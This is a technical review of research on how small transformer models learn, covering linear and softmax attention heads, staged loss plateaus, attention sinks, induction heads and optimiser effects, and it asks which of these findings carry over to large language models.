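One layer of linear attention with a merged key-query matrix shows a single drop in loss. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also trained the layer with separate key and query matrices. In the simplest version, each of these matrices contributes a single vector per head, $k_h$ for the key and $q_h$ for the query, and the layer predicts

$$\hat y_q=\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h\,(\beta^\top k_h)(q_h^\top x_q).$$

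This layer can express the same functions as the merged one if it has at least as many heads as the input has entries. It trains differently because each head multiplies three trainable factors instead of two.

The difference shows up in the fixed points. The merged layer has two, if one counts only the different functions they compute: either it has learned nothing or it has learned everything. The layer with separate matrices has a fixed point for every subset of the eigenvectors of the input covariance, so inputs with four entries give $2^4=16$. (Each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector.)

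Suppose a layer has learned only the first eigenvector. If its key and query matrices are merged, the value weight is already nonzero, so the key-query matrix immediately gets a gradient in the missing directions. If they are separate, the active head's key and query vectors both lie along the first eigenvector, so neither gets a gradient in any other direction. The unused heads are still near zero, where they barely learn, so training stalls until one of them grows.

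When the weights start small, training passes near five of the 16 fixed points, and the model learns the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues. Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated this with eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and prompts of 31 pairs. The loss dropped four times, and the plateaus matched the theory well. The table gives the predicted losses and the time from the start of training until the model learns each eigenvector, relative to the time for the first.

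| Eigenvectors learned | Loss | Next eigenvalue | Relative time to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | (none) | (none) |

The times follow from an equation for the head that is about to grow. Its value weight, key vector and query vector have the same size $v$, and for an eigenvalue $\lambda$,

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-c\lambda^3v^5,\qquad c=1+\frac{1+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}.$$

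While $v$ is small, only the first term matters, and the wait is about $\tau/(\lambda^2v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the starting size. Halving $v_0` therefore doubles the wait, whereas halving the starting weights in the merged layer only adds a fixed amount of time. Using the merged layer to predict how initialisation affects plateaus would therefore give the wrong rule for this layer.

### What the layer computes if training stops early

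If training stops at a plateau, the layer performs principal component regression. With long prompts, $\beta$ is close to $\Lambda w$, where $w$ is the hidden rule. A head that has learned one eigenvector of $\Lambda$ divides the component of $\beta$ along it by its eigenvalue, which recovers the component of $w$ in that direction. After $m$ drops in the loss, the layer has recovered $w$ along the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most, and it ignores the rest of the query.

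For example, suppose the two input entries are independent with variances 4 and 1, the hidden rule is $w=(3,5)$, and the query is $(2,1)$. The right answer is $3\cdot2+5\cdot1=11$. After the first drop, the layer uses only the first entry and predicts 6. After the second, it predicts 11. Both layers end at the same solution, but only the one with separate matrices pauses at 6.

The number of plateaus also depends on how many pairs of key and query vectors each head has. With eight-entry inputs, heads with one pair gave eight plateaus, heads with two pairs gave four clear ones, and heads with four pairs gave two. All pairs in a head share one value weight, so once the first pair has made that weight grow, the others learn quickly. Separating the matrices therefore matters most when heads are narrow. Heads used in practice are usually narrow because engineers tend to choose head widths that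 add up to the length of the token vector.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues then repeated the simulations with softmax attention. The merged version again had one drop, and the version with separate single-vector keys and queries had several, with much slower stretches between them. The theory does not cover softmax attention, but the contrast is evidently not specific to linear attention.

### Which solution the weights favour

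In regression with unlimited prompts, the loss fixes the whole product of the key and query matrices, so separate matrices and a merged matrix must end with the same product. Other data may leave some attention scores undetermined. Training then favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) if the matrices are separate, and a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) if they are merged (Tarzanagh et al., 2023; Sheen et al., 2024).

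Weight decay gives a simple way to see the difference. Suppose a head has to score two possible queries against two possible keys. Training requires scores of 4, 2 and 2 for three of the pairs, but the fourth pair never occurs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the training data fix three scores in a two-by-two table at 4, 2 and 2, and leave the score $x$ of a new pair undetermined. With a merged matrix, weak weight decay minimises the sum of squared entries, $24+x^2$, so $x=0$. With separate matrices, weight decay acts on the two factors whose product is the table. If $x=1$, the table is the product of the vector $(2,1)$ with itself, and the squared entries of the factors add up to 10. If $x=0$, they add up to at least 11.3. Separate matrices therefore favour $x=1$, which continues the pattern of the known scores. The two heads agree on all the training data but give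 the new pair different scores.

The same effect produced the sparse spectrum in Boncoraglio and colleagues' tied attention. It helps when the correct attention scores have a simple structure, but can mislead otherwise.

### Evidence that merging makes little difference

Li, Bai and Huang (2025), in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, compared merged and separate matrices and found little difference. They trained one layer of linear attention both ways, with the value matrix fixed at the identity and inputs of 20 entries. With 720 training prompts, both versions learned nearly the same diagonal weights, and the version with separate matrices converged slightly faster on new tasks. With 120 prompts, neither learned the right weights. Training looked similar in both, but the version with separate matrices ended with a lower error on new prompts. In the supplement, they cite these results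 to justify merging, but in the main text they describe the learning dynamics as different and only the performance as the same.

Ahn, Yun and colleagues also merged the matrices in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023), and found that a standard version with separate matrices had a largely similar loss curve.

These experiments are a weak test of the staged learning that Zhang, Singh and colleagues describe. The inputs in Li and colleagues' experiments and in Ahn and colleagues' default task vary equally in every direction, so the eigenvalues are all equal and can't determine the order in which the layer learns the directions. Li and colleagues also use full-sized key and query matrices, and wide heads show few separate plateaus. Merging the matrices seems safe for finding the final solution of a regression task with plenty of data, but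 not for counting the drops in loss or explaining their order.

### What a second softmax head adds

In linear attention with merged matrices, extra heads end up as scaled copies of one another. Softmax heads behave differently. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one layer of softmax attention on prompts of 40 noisy pairs with five-entry inputs. Whatever the number of heads, each head came to depend on just two numbers. One, $\omega$, sets how strongly the head prefers examples similar to the query, and the other, $\mu$, scales its output:

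$$\text{head}(x_q)=\mu\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_ny_n,\qquad a_n=\frac{e^{\omega x_n^\top x_q}}{\sum_me^{\omega x_m^\top x_q}} .$$

A single head is a poor fit for linear regression because its attention weights always add up to one. For a prompt with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 0, the right answer is 0. But both scores are zero, so the head gives the two examples equal weight and outputs $4.5\mu$. A second head with opposite signs for $\omega$ and $\mu$ outputs $-4.5\mu$, so the two outputs add up to 0.

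Models with two heads learned exactly this arrangement. A single head ended with $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$, whereas two heads ended with about ±0.13 and ±3.50. When $\omega$ is small, the exponential is nearly linear, and the pair of heads computes approximately

$$\frac{2\mu\omega}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n(x_n-\bar x)^\top x_q,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input in the prompt. This is one step of gradient descent with learning rate $2\mu\omega\approx0.89$, apart from the subtraction of $\bar x$. A single head can't use such a small $\omega$, because it would need a large $\mu$ to compensate, and that would magnify the irrelevant average of the outputs.

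He and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the loss. With their settings, its minimum is about 0.37 for one head and 0.22 for two, and noise in the outputs accounts for 0.10 of each. A third or fourth head brought no further improvement. The extra heads either split the computation with the first two or dropped to nearly zero, so the model computed almost the same function.

The signs pair up early in training. While the weights are small, $\omega$ and $\mu$ in each head push each other towards the same sign, like the two weights in the earlier saddle-point example. A separate term in the gradient pushes the sum of all $\mu$ values towards zero, which makes some heads positive and others negative. With a single head, this term hinders learning because it pushes the only $\mu$ towards zero, where it is not useful.

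More than two heads can help on harder tasks. When He and colleagues gave the model several regression tasks at once, different heads handled different tasks if there were enough heads. If there were slightly too few, some heads handled several tasks.

### More heads in deeper models

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, studied sparse regression, in which only 4 of the 16 input entries affect the output. Their models had several layers, and the error fell as the number of heads increased. They then switched off one head at a time in the trained models and found that the heads in the first layer all mattered about equally, while in each later layer one head mattered far more than the rest.

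They then pruned the later layers to a single head each and trained the model further. The pruned model performed almost as well as the original, and better than a model that had one head per layer from the start. This suggests that the additional heads are useful mainly in the first layer.

Their proposed explanation is that the first layer rescales the inputs and the later layers do gradient descent on the result. For each input entry $j$, the first layer would estimate its correlation with the output,

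$$\hat r_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_{nj}y_n,$$

and multiply the entry by it. If the input has two independent entries of variance 1 and the hidden rule is $(3,0)$, the estimates are close to 3 and 0. The rescaling triples the useful entry and nearly removes the other, so the later layers have less noise to fit. Different heads can rescale different entries, which one head cannot easily do. Chen, Zhao and Zou constructed a linear-attention model that works this way and proved that, with enough examples, this method beats ordinary gradient descent and ridge regression on sparse problems.

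They also tested the idea on trained models by running gradient descent on the first layer's output. The error fell further when that layer had four or eight heads than when it had one. This fits the proposed method but does not establish that the heads compute these particular correlations. The study does not analyse training dynamics, so it does not explain how the first layer comes to use its heads differently.

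### Many heads or many layers

Full-scale models could in principle have one head per layer and make up for it with more layers. Liu, Liu and Han (2021) tested this in *Multi-head or Single-head?* by rearranging three standard models. They gave each head its own layer with a narrower MLP, and kept the total number of heads and weights roughly the same.

| Model | Original | Single-head version | Test | Original score | Single-head score |
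|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 6 + 6 layers, 8 heads | 48 + 48 layers | English to German (BLEU) | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| BERT-base | 12 layers, 12 heads | 144 layers | SQuAD questions (F1) | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| BERT-large | 24 layers, 16 heads | 384 layers | SQuAD questions (F1) | 84.3 | 85.7 |

The deep single-head models also did better on most of the language-understanding tasks in the GLUE benchmark. Liu and colleagues argue that a head can use the outputs of heads in earlier layers but not those of other heads in its own layer.

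However, two of the three single-head models failed to train without a special initialisation method, and the third was sensitive to its starting weights. Training computation for the single-head translation model also took about twice as long. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of multiple heads is stable training.

The result offers little support for studying models with one head and one layer, because depth compensated for the missing heads and a one-layer model lacks that depth. A study of a shallow single-head model also leaves out the training instability of very deep stacks, a problem that multiple heads seem to solve in practice.

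### Does linear attention train like a transformer?

Ahn and colleagues asked whether linear attention reproduces the features that make ordinary transformers difficult to train. One is that Adam trains transformers much better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does, although SGD works well for image-recognition networks. Another is heavy-tailed gradient noise, meaning that the gradient from a small batch of data sometimes differs from the average gradient by far more than would be likely under a Gaussian distribution.

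In a three-layer linear transformer without MLPs, trained on regression prompts of 20 input-output pairs with five-dimensional inputs, Adam again did much better than SGD, and the gradient noise was again heavy-tailed. Both effects became stronger when the inputs were heavy-tailed or the model had more layers.

SGD and Adam also led the model through regions of the loss surface with different curvature. Ahn and colleagues measured this with a condition number, the steepest curvature of the loss divided by the median curvature. A high value slows gradient descent, because a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in most others. In full transformers, earlier researchers found condition numbers 1.4 to 3.5 times as high under SGD as under Adam. In the linear model, the ratio was about 1.6 to 1.8 on the default task and reached 9.6 with heavy-tailed inputs.

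This is good evidence that neither the softmax nor the MLP is necessary for these difficulties, but weaker evidence about their cause. For instance, heavy-tailed noise cannot fully explain Adam's advantage in real transformers, because the advantage remains when each step uses all the training data and there is no such noise. The linear model does not explain the difficulties, though it may be a convenient place to test explanations.

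Ahn and colleagues also describe three layers with five-entry inputs as the simplest setting that shows all the features they looked for. The exactly solvable one-layer models are simpler than that, so a theorist who wants to explain why Adam is needed may have to give up some of the mathematics that made linear attention attractive.

### Tasks that favour linear or softmax attention

Linear attention suits linear regression unusually well. In Ahn and colleagues' three-layer models, loss fell much faster with linear attention than with softmax attention. They also cite von Oswald and colleagues' finding that softmax attention needs twice as many heads to match linear attention. This fits with the pairs of opposite heads that He and colleagues found.

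Softmax attention generalizes better than linear attention to prompts of different lengths. He et al. trained models on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. The error of the softmax models kept falling as prompts grew longer, but the error of linear attention began to rise beyond 40 examples. Its learned weights included a fixed factor of 1/40, which turns a sum over 40 examples into an average. With 80 examples, the sum is about twice as large, and so is the prediction.

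A linear layer that divides by the actual number of examples, as in the formulas earlier in this report, does not have this problem. He and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, such as $1+\tanh(x)$, while keeping the sum of the weights at one. These models learned nearly the same predictor and also handled longer prompts. The advantage therefore comes from the normalisation and does not require the exponential.

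The shape of the exponential does matter on classification tasks. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer, single-head models to classify a point on a sphere, given a prompt of other labelled points. Each prompt has its own hidden class vectors, and a point belongs to the class whose vector is nearest.

Linear attention can solve this task by taking a gradient descent step on the cross-entropy loss. In effect, it compares the query with the average of each class, which fails when a class covers a wide region. Suppose two points of class A lie on a circle at −60° and 60°, two points of class B lie at 80° and 100°, and the query lies at 60°, on a point of class A. The average dot product with the query is 0.25 for class A and 0.85 for class B, so linear attention predicts class B.

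Softmax attention can give nearby points much more weight than distant ones. If it multiplies the dot products by 20 before taking exponentials, the class A point at 60° gets 76% of the attention and the model chooses A. Dragutinović and colleagues show that softmax attention amounts to gradient descent with a kernel, a function that measures similarity by distance. The effective learning rate also adapts to the prompt, shrinking when many examples lie close to the query.

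The trained models behaved much like these constructions, and softmax attention did better than linear attention on the difficult versions of the task. Further tests indicated that it needed both the kernel and the adaptive learning rate for this advantage. Researchers who compare the two only on linear regression would miss it, because that task rewards a model for treating distant examples linearly.

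### The choice of optimiser

A newer alternative to Adam is Muon, an optimiser that developers have used to train models including DeepSeek-V4. For each weight matrix, ordinary gradient descent computes an update matrix, whose singular value decomposition is $G=USV^\top$. Muon replaces it with approximately

$$UV^\top,$$

which sets all the nonzero singular values to one. An update with strengths of 3 and 0.1 in two directions thus becomes an update with equal strengths.

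*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examined how this affects the order of learning, using a simplified Muon without momentum for the theory. The earlier deep linear network, with a sum mode of strength 3 and a difference mode of strength 1, illustrates the result. Gradient flow learned the sum mode first. Under simplified Muon, both weights in each mode grow at the same constant speed, so from a tiny start a mode's strength is about $t^2$ until it reaches its target. The difference mode therefore finishes first, at time 1, and the sum mode finishes at time 1.73.

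They found a similar change in linear attention with several heads. Gradient descent learns the heads one at a time, as in the four-drop example, but simplified Muon learns them all together. Because simplified Muon does not linger near the saddle points, the staged learning described by Zhang, Singh and colleagues disappears, even though the architecture and data are the same.

In some of the experiments, faster learning came with worse generalization. In one, a linear network had to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of formats. With SGD, the network found a shared representation of the numbers and also got the unseen combinations right. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the others. Similarly, a two-layer softmax transformer extrapolated to related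 new data after training with SGD but not after training with full Muon.

SGD, the slower optimiser, was not always better than Muon. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath also trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, each with an extra pixel whose position gave away the answer. When the pixel was faint, the SGD-trained network relied more on the digit's shape and did better on images without the pixel, but when the pixel was bright, SGD learned that shortcut first and Muon did better. Learning the strongest pattern first helps only if that pattern carries over to new data.

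He and colleagues, by contrast, found that their results on softmax regression were not sensitive to the choice of optimiser. The tasks may explain the difference. Memorising doesn't help in their regression task, and all the multi-head models converged on nearly the same predictor. In the format-translation task, a network can fit the training data perfectly with or without a shared representation, so the optimiser determines which solution it finds.

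## Which findings from small models have held in language models?

Several findings from stripped-down transformers also hold in language models with many layers and MLPs. The match is usually qualitative rather than numerical: the same structure appears, or the same parts change in the same order. Some of this agreement is weaker evidence because researchers already knew what language models did before they built the small model that explains it.

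### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) followed 34 transformers through training to find out whether these heads matter in larger models. The smallest transformer had one layer and no MLP, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

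"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identified induction heads by their behaviour, because circuits are hard to read from the weights of a model with MLPs. The test showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's logit. The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

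In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, at roughly 1 to 3 billion training tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones. One-layer models showed neither change.

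After the jump, the models predicted repeated text better, but sometimes predicted repetition where there was none. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

One experiment tested a prediction that Olsson and colleagues had made beforehand. They built models in which an induction head doesn't need a second layer, because each head can mix the previous token's key into the current one:

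$$k_j'=\sigma k_j+(1-\sigma)k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with this change should show it too, and they did. Two-layer models with the change showed it earlier than usual. The researchers did not try the change in deeper models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports experiments that removed heads one at a time from trained small models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The paper has no such results for large models, so it rates its evidence for them as weaker.

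| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Even the correlation is loose in the large models, because the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints of each, with the number of steps doubling from one checkpoint to the next. For most of these models, the checkpoints nearest the jump were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. Other mechanisms that combine several layers could have formed between the same two checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most convincing alternative explanation, and later studies have also questioned how much induction heads matter.

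The findings still agree qualitatively. Induction heads appeared in models of every size with at least two layers, and some did more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test with random sequences and also helped to sort phrases such as "blue cherry" and "June lion" into numbered categories. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. The findings can't be compared quantitatively because research on the small models had not predicted when the jump would come or how large it would be.

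Small models also offer more than one explanation for the suddenness. In earlier sections, it came from weights that multiply one another and start near a saddle point. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead calculated which attention pattern a one-layer model is most likely to have after training on a given amount of data. The task was to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the most likely pattern switched abruptly from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, the copying pattern grew gradually. This switch depends on the amount of data, whereas the jump in language models happens during training. Lavie and colleagues also tested their theory only on small models.

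### Heads that park their attention on the first token

In many language models, some heads put most of their attention on the first token, even if it is only a start marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is unusually small, so these heads add little to the output. Its residual vector, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, is unusually large.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues reproduced the attention sink and the small value vector in a transformer with one layer, one head and an MLP. The training text imitated the character statistics of Shakespeare, except that after "t", "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one before that trigger. For example, "he" was followed by "h".

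The MLP learned the ordinary character statistics and the attention head learned the copying. When the current character was not a trigger, no copying was needed, but the head's softmax weights still had to sum to one. The head put that weight on the start marker, whose value vector had shrunk. Removing the head's output left the predictions for ordinary characters unchanged.

To explain how the sink forms, Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which the MLP has already learned its part. Suppose the head's score for the start marker is $\alpha$ and its scores for the $M$ other tokens are zero. The marker's weight is then $e^\alpha/(e^\alpha+M)$. The remaining attention disturbs the prediction, and when $\alpha$ is large, this disturbance is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. The gradient is proportional to its square, so

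$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\propto e^{-2\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx\tfrac12\ln t+\text{constant}.$$

With 100 other tokens, a score of 5 gives the marker 60% of the attention. Ten times as much training would raise the score to 6.15 and the marker's share to 82%, and a hundred times as much would raise them to 7.30 and 94%.

As the marker gets more attention, its value vector has more influence on the output, so training removes whatever in that vector harms the predictions. A harmless value vector in turn makes the marker a better place to put unneeded attention. The theorem derives each effect with the other held fixed. It also allows stable solutions without a strong sink, so it does not fully explain why training produces one.

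Guo and colleagues then tested two predictions in language models. One was that if a head attends to the first token only when its function is not needed, it should be active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, they found a head in layer 16 that attended to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Switching it off made the model's predictions much worse on code and had almost no effect on Wikipedia text. They chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret, but many others also varied with the text.

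The other prediction concerned training, so Guo and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo, another model with 7 billion weights, using the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and the full stops rose quickly and then stayed between 90% and 100%. They graded the agreement on four points.

| Predicted behaviour of the sink token | Theory | Small trained models | Language models |
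|---|---|---|---|
| Its attention score grows with the logarithm of time | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other tokens all give it nearly the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its residual vector grows in proportion to time | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |

The logarithmic growth is the most specific numerical prediction. In OLMo, the score rose roughly logarithmically between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but the researchers had only four checkpoints in that range, and many curves that flatten over time would fit four points.

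Researchers had already seen the sinks, small value vectors and large residual vectors in language models, so the small model explained known facts. The nearly equal scores are better evidence that findings from the small model carry over, because nobody had reported them before Guo and colleagues derived them from the small model and then found them in OLMo.

They also predicted that sinks would disappear if the attention weights no longer had to sum to one. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU removed the sinks in the small model. They did not test this in a language model, but they cite Gu and colleagues (2024), who prevented sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid.

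The one-layer model could not have shown large residual vectors, which appeared only in models with at least three layers trained with Adam. With stochastic gradient descent, the sinks remained but these vectors did not form.

### Early weights as corpus statistics

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, object that much of the earlier theory used artificial language, altered architectures and unusual training methods. They cite *Scan and Snap* for its simplified architecture and *Birth of a Transformer* for its partly frozen weights. Their own model can have several layers and keeps residual connections and positional encodings, and all its weights are trained together on natural text. It is still simplified, with no MLPs, one head per layer, merged key-query matrices and one-hot vectors in place of embeddings.

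The analysis covers only the start of training, when all the weights are close to zero, to keep the mathematics manageable. The gradient then depends mainly on three statistics of the text. The first, $B$, records how often one token directly follows another, as "ball" follows "red". The second measures how interchangeable two tokens are, such as "she" and "he", based on the tokens that tend to precede them. The third, $\Phi$, records which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token, as "pond" does before "fish".

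At first only the output matrix has a gradient. The value matrices begin to change at the second step, once the output matrix can pass a signal back to them, and the attention matrices at the third. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the main terms are

$$W_{\text{out}}\approx s\eta B,\qquad V\approx\binom s2\eta^2\,\Phi^\top B^\top,\qquad W_{KQ}\approx\left[3\binom s4+2\binom s3\right]\eta^4Q .$$

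Here $Q$ combines all three statistics to measure how much attending to one token helps predict what follows another. The output matrix grows in proportion to time, the value matrices roughly with the square of time, and the attention matrices with its fourth power. The output matrix comes first, as in Bietti and colleagues' model.

The theorem covers very few steps. For sequences of length $T$ and a model with $L$ layers, it requires

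$$s\le\frac1\eta\min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\frac{1}{12L}\right).$$

With three layers and sequences of 200 tokens, that allows five training steps at a learning rate of 0.005 and none at 0.05. At these settings, the error that the theorem allows for the attention matrices is also hundreds of times larger than the main term, so the evidence for their formula comes from experiments. The theorem also requires the number of layers to be at most $\sqrt T/4$ for sequences of $T$ tokens, so a model with 24 layers would need sequences of at least 9,216 tokens.

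The formulas held for much longer than the theorem guarantees. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. They compared predicted and trained weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then, the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, which is the loss from random guessing among 3,000 words.

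The match is numerically close, and Im and colleagues calculated the prediction from the text alone, without using the trained weights. But cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so it does not test the predicted growth rates.

They also removed the predicted part from each trained matrix in turn. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, and removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from an attention matrix never raised the loss above 5.36. The theory predicts that attention changes least, but the small effect on loss also means that the predicted attention pattern made almost no difference to the model's performance at that point.

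The larger test used Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLPs, 24 layers and many heads per layer. Its matrices have different dimensions from those in the theory, so Im and colleagues could not compare them directly. Instead, they fed in one token at a time and recorded which tokens the model represented similarly. They then compared these similarities with those the theory predicts from 100,000 samples of web text.

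Early in training, the reported agreement with the theory was very strong for the token representations in every layer, and for attention in every layer except the first. The agreement later faded, starting in the earlier layers. Results were similar with a second collection of web text. Leaving out the MLP's contribution made little difference except in the first layer. These results give the theory qualitative support, but the test covers only relations between single tokens, averaged over heads, and cannot show how the model uses a longer context.

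### When induction heads appear

None of these studies tests a small-model law about timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) provide data for such a test in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on web text, varying the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context length $C$ from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also analysed six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted three straight segments to the curve of the strongest induction head's score, and took the end of the first, flat segment as the moment of emergence.

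No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. For the other 35 models, a simple formula gives the number of updates before induction heads appear:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}} .$$

Model size had no significant effect, so findings about timing in a two-layer model may apply to much larger ones. The table below compares the formula with averages from three training runs for each of six settings.

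| Batch size | Context length | Updates according to the formula | Updates measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to measurements they had already made, so it describes those results rather than predicting them from theory. They report a correlation of 0.986 between the fitted and measured numbers of training tokens. Part of that correlation is automatic because both numbers include tokens per update as a factor. When they fitted the formula to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates (on a logarithmic scale).

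The effect of context length also weakens as contexts grow. The formula uses a single exponent of 0.62, but the exponent implied by the table's measurements falls from about 0.80 between 64 and 256 tokens to 0.53 between 256 and 1,024, and to 0.16 between 1,024 and 2,048.

Extending the formula to longer contexts is therefore risky. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update. For these settings, the formula predicts the jump at 0.37 billion training tokens, but it came at 1 to 3 billion. Other differences may have contributed to the gap, including a learning rate that rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

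The formula does not fit the small-model law for context length. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should quadruple the number of updates. In the language models, doubling it cut the number by about a third on average. The laws of Gibson and colleagues predict a smaller increase, but they also fail to match this decrease.

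The quadratic law includes only some of the effects of longer contexts. Under its assumptions, every update uses the average gradient over all possible data, so extra tokens cannot make the gradient more accurate, and each context contains a single useful pair. In real training, a longer context gives each update more tokens to learn from and contains more repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the share of tokens that had already appeared in the same context rose from 17% with 64 tokens to 46% with 1,024. The chance that such a token was followed by a continuation it had already had in that context rose from 7% to 14%.

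However, repetition alone may not explain when induction heads appear. When Aoyama and colleagues changed only the share of passages with repeated token pairs, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not clearly change when they appeared.

They suggest that the benefits of longer contexts eventually level off, and that the difficulty of finding the right token could then make induction heads form later, as it does in synthetic recall tasks. They see signs of this reversal in some runs with very long contexts, but do not know whether it is systematic or what causes it. Testing the quadratic law directly would require lengthening the context while keeping the tokens per update and the amount of repetition fixed.

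## Where do findings from small models fail to carry over?

Findings from small models have failed to carry over for four main reasons. Researchers may have trained the small model on a different kind of task, removed a part that turned out to matter, or used a model too small to rely on the same mechanism as a larger one. They may also have shown that a transformer could solve a task without showing that training would find the solution.

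### A different task: in-context learning as gradient descent

Some researchers have extended the regression result to language models, proposing that a model with a few examples in its prompt in effect trains itself on them by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue that the evidence supports only a narrow hypothesis, that for a given task some set of weights makes a transformer work this way. They argue that it does not support the broader hypothesis that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any transformer pretrained on natural text and any well-defined task.

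One reason findings from small models can fail to carry over is that earlier studies trained and tested their models on regression prompts. Language models develop the ability to learn from examples by predicting ordinary text, not by training on such prompts alone.

Shen and colleagues also object to the hand-built weights. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the gradient-descent construction would need query and key matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Sparsity is a weak test, though, because rotating all the token vectors would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the layer computes.

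A stronger objection concerns the order of the examples. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), a gradient step uses the average of the products 3 and 12, which is the same in either order. Language models, however, change their predictions when the examples in a prompt are reordered. In a test with ten orders of eight news-classification examples, LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to order when it read the examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, even with optimisers whose results can depend on order.

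The researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets. They either gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes, updating all the weights or only one layer's value matrix. For each method, they recorded the model's ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed this list less than switching to any of the fine-tuned models did. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

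These results count against the idea that prompting works like ordinary fine-tuning. They don't rule out gradient descent on some small implicit model inside the network, and Shen and colleagues concede that they could not search every subset of weights for such a model.

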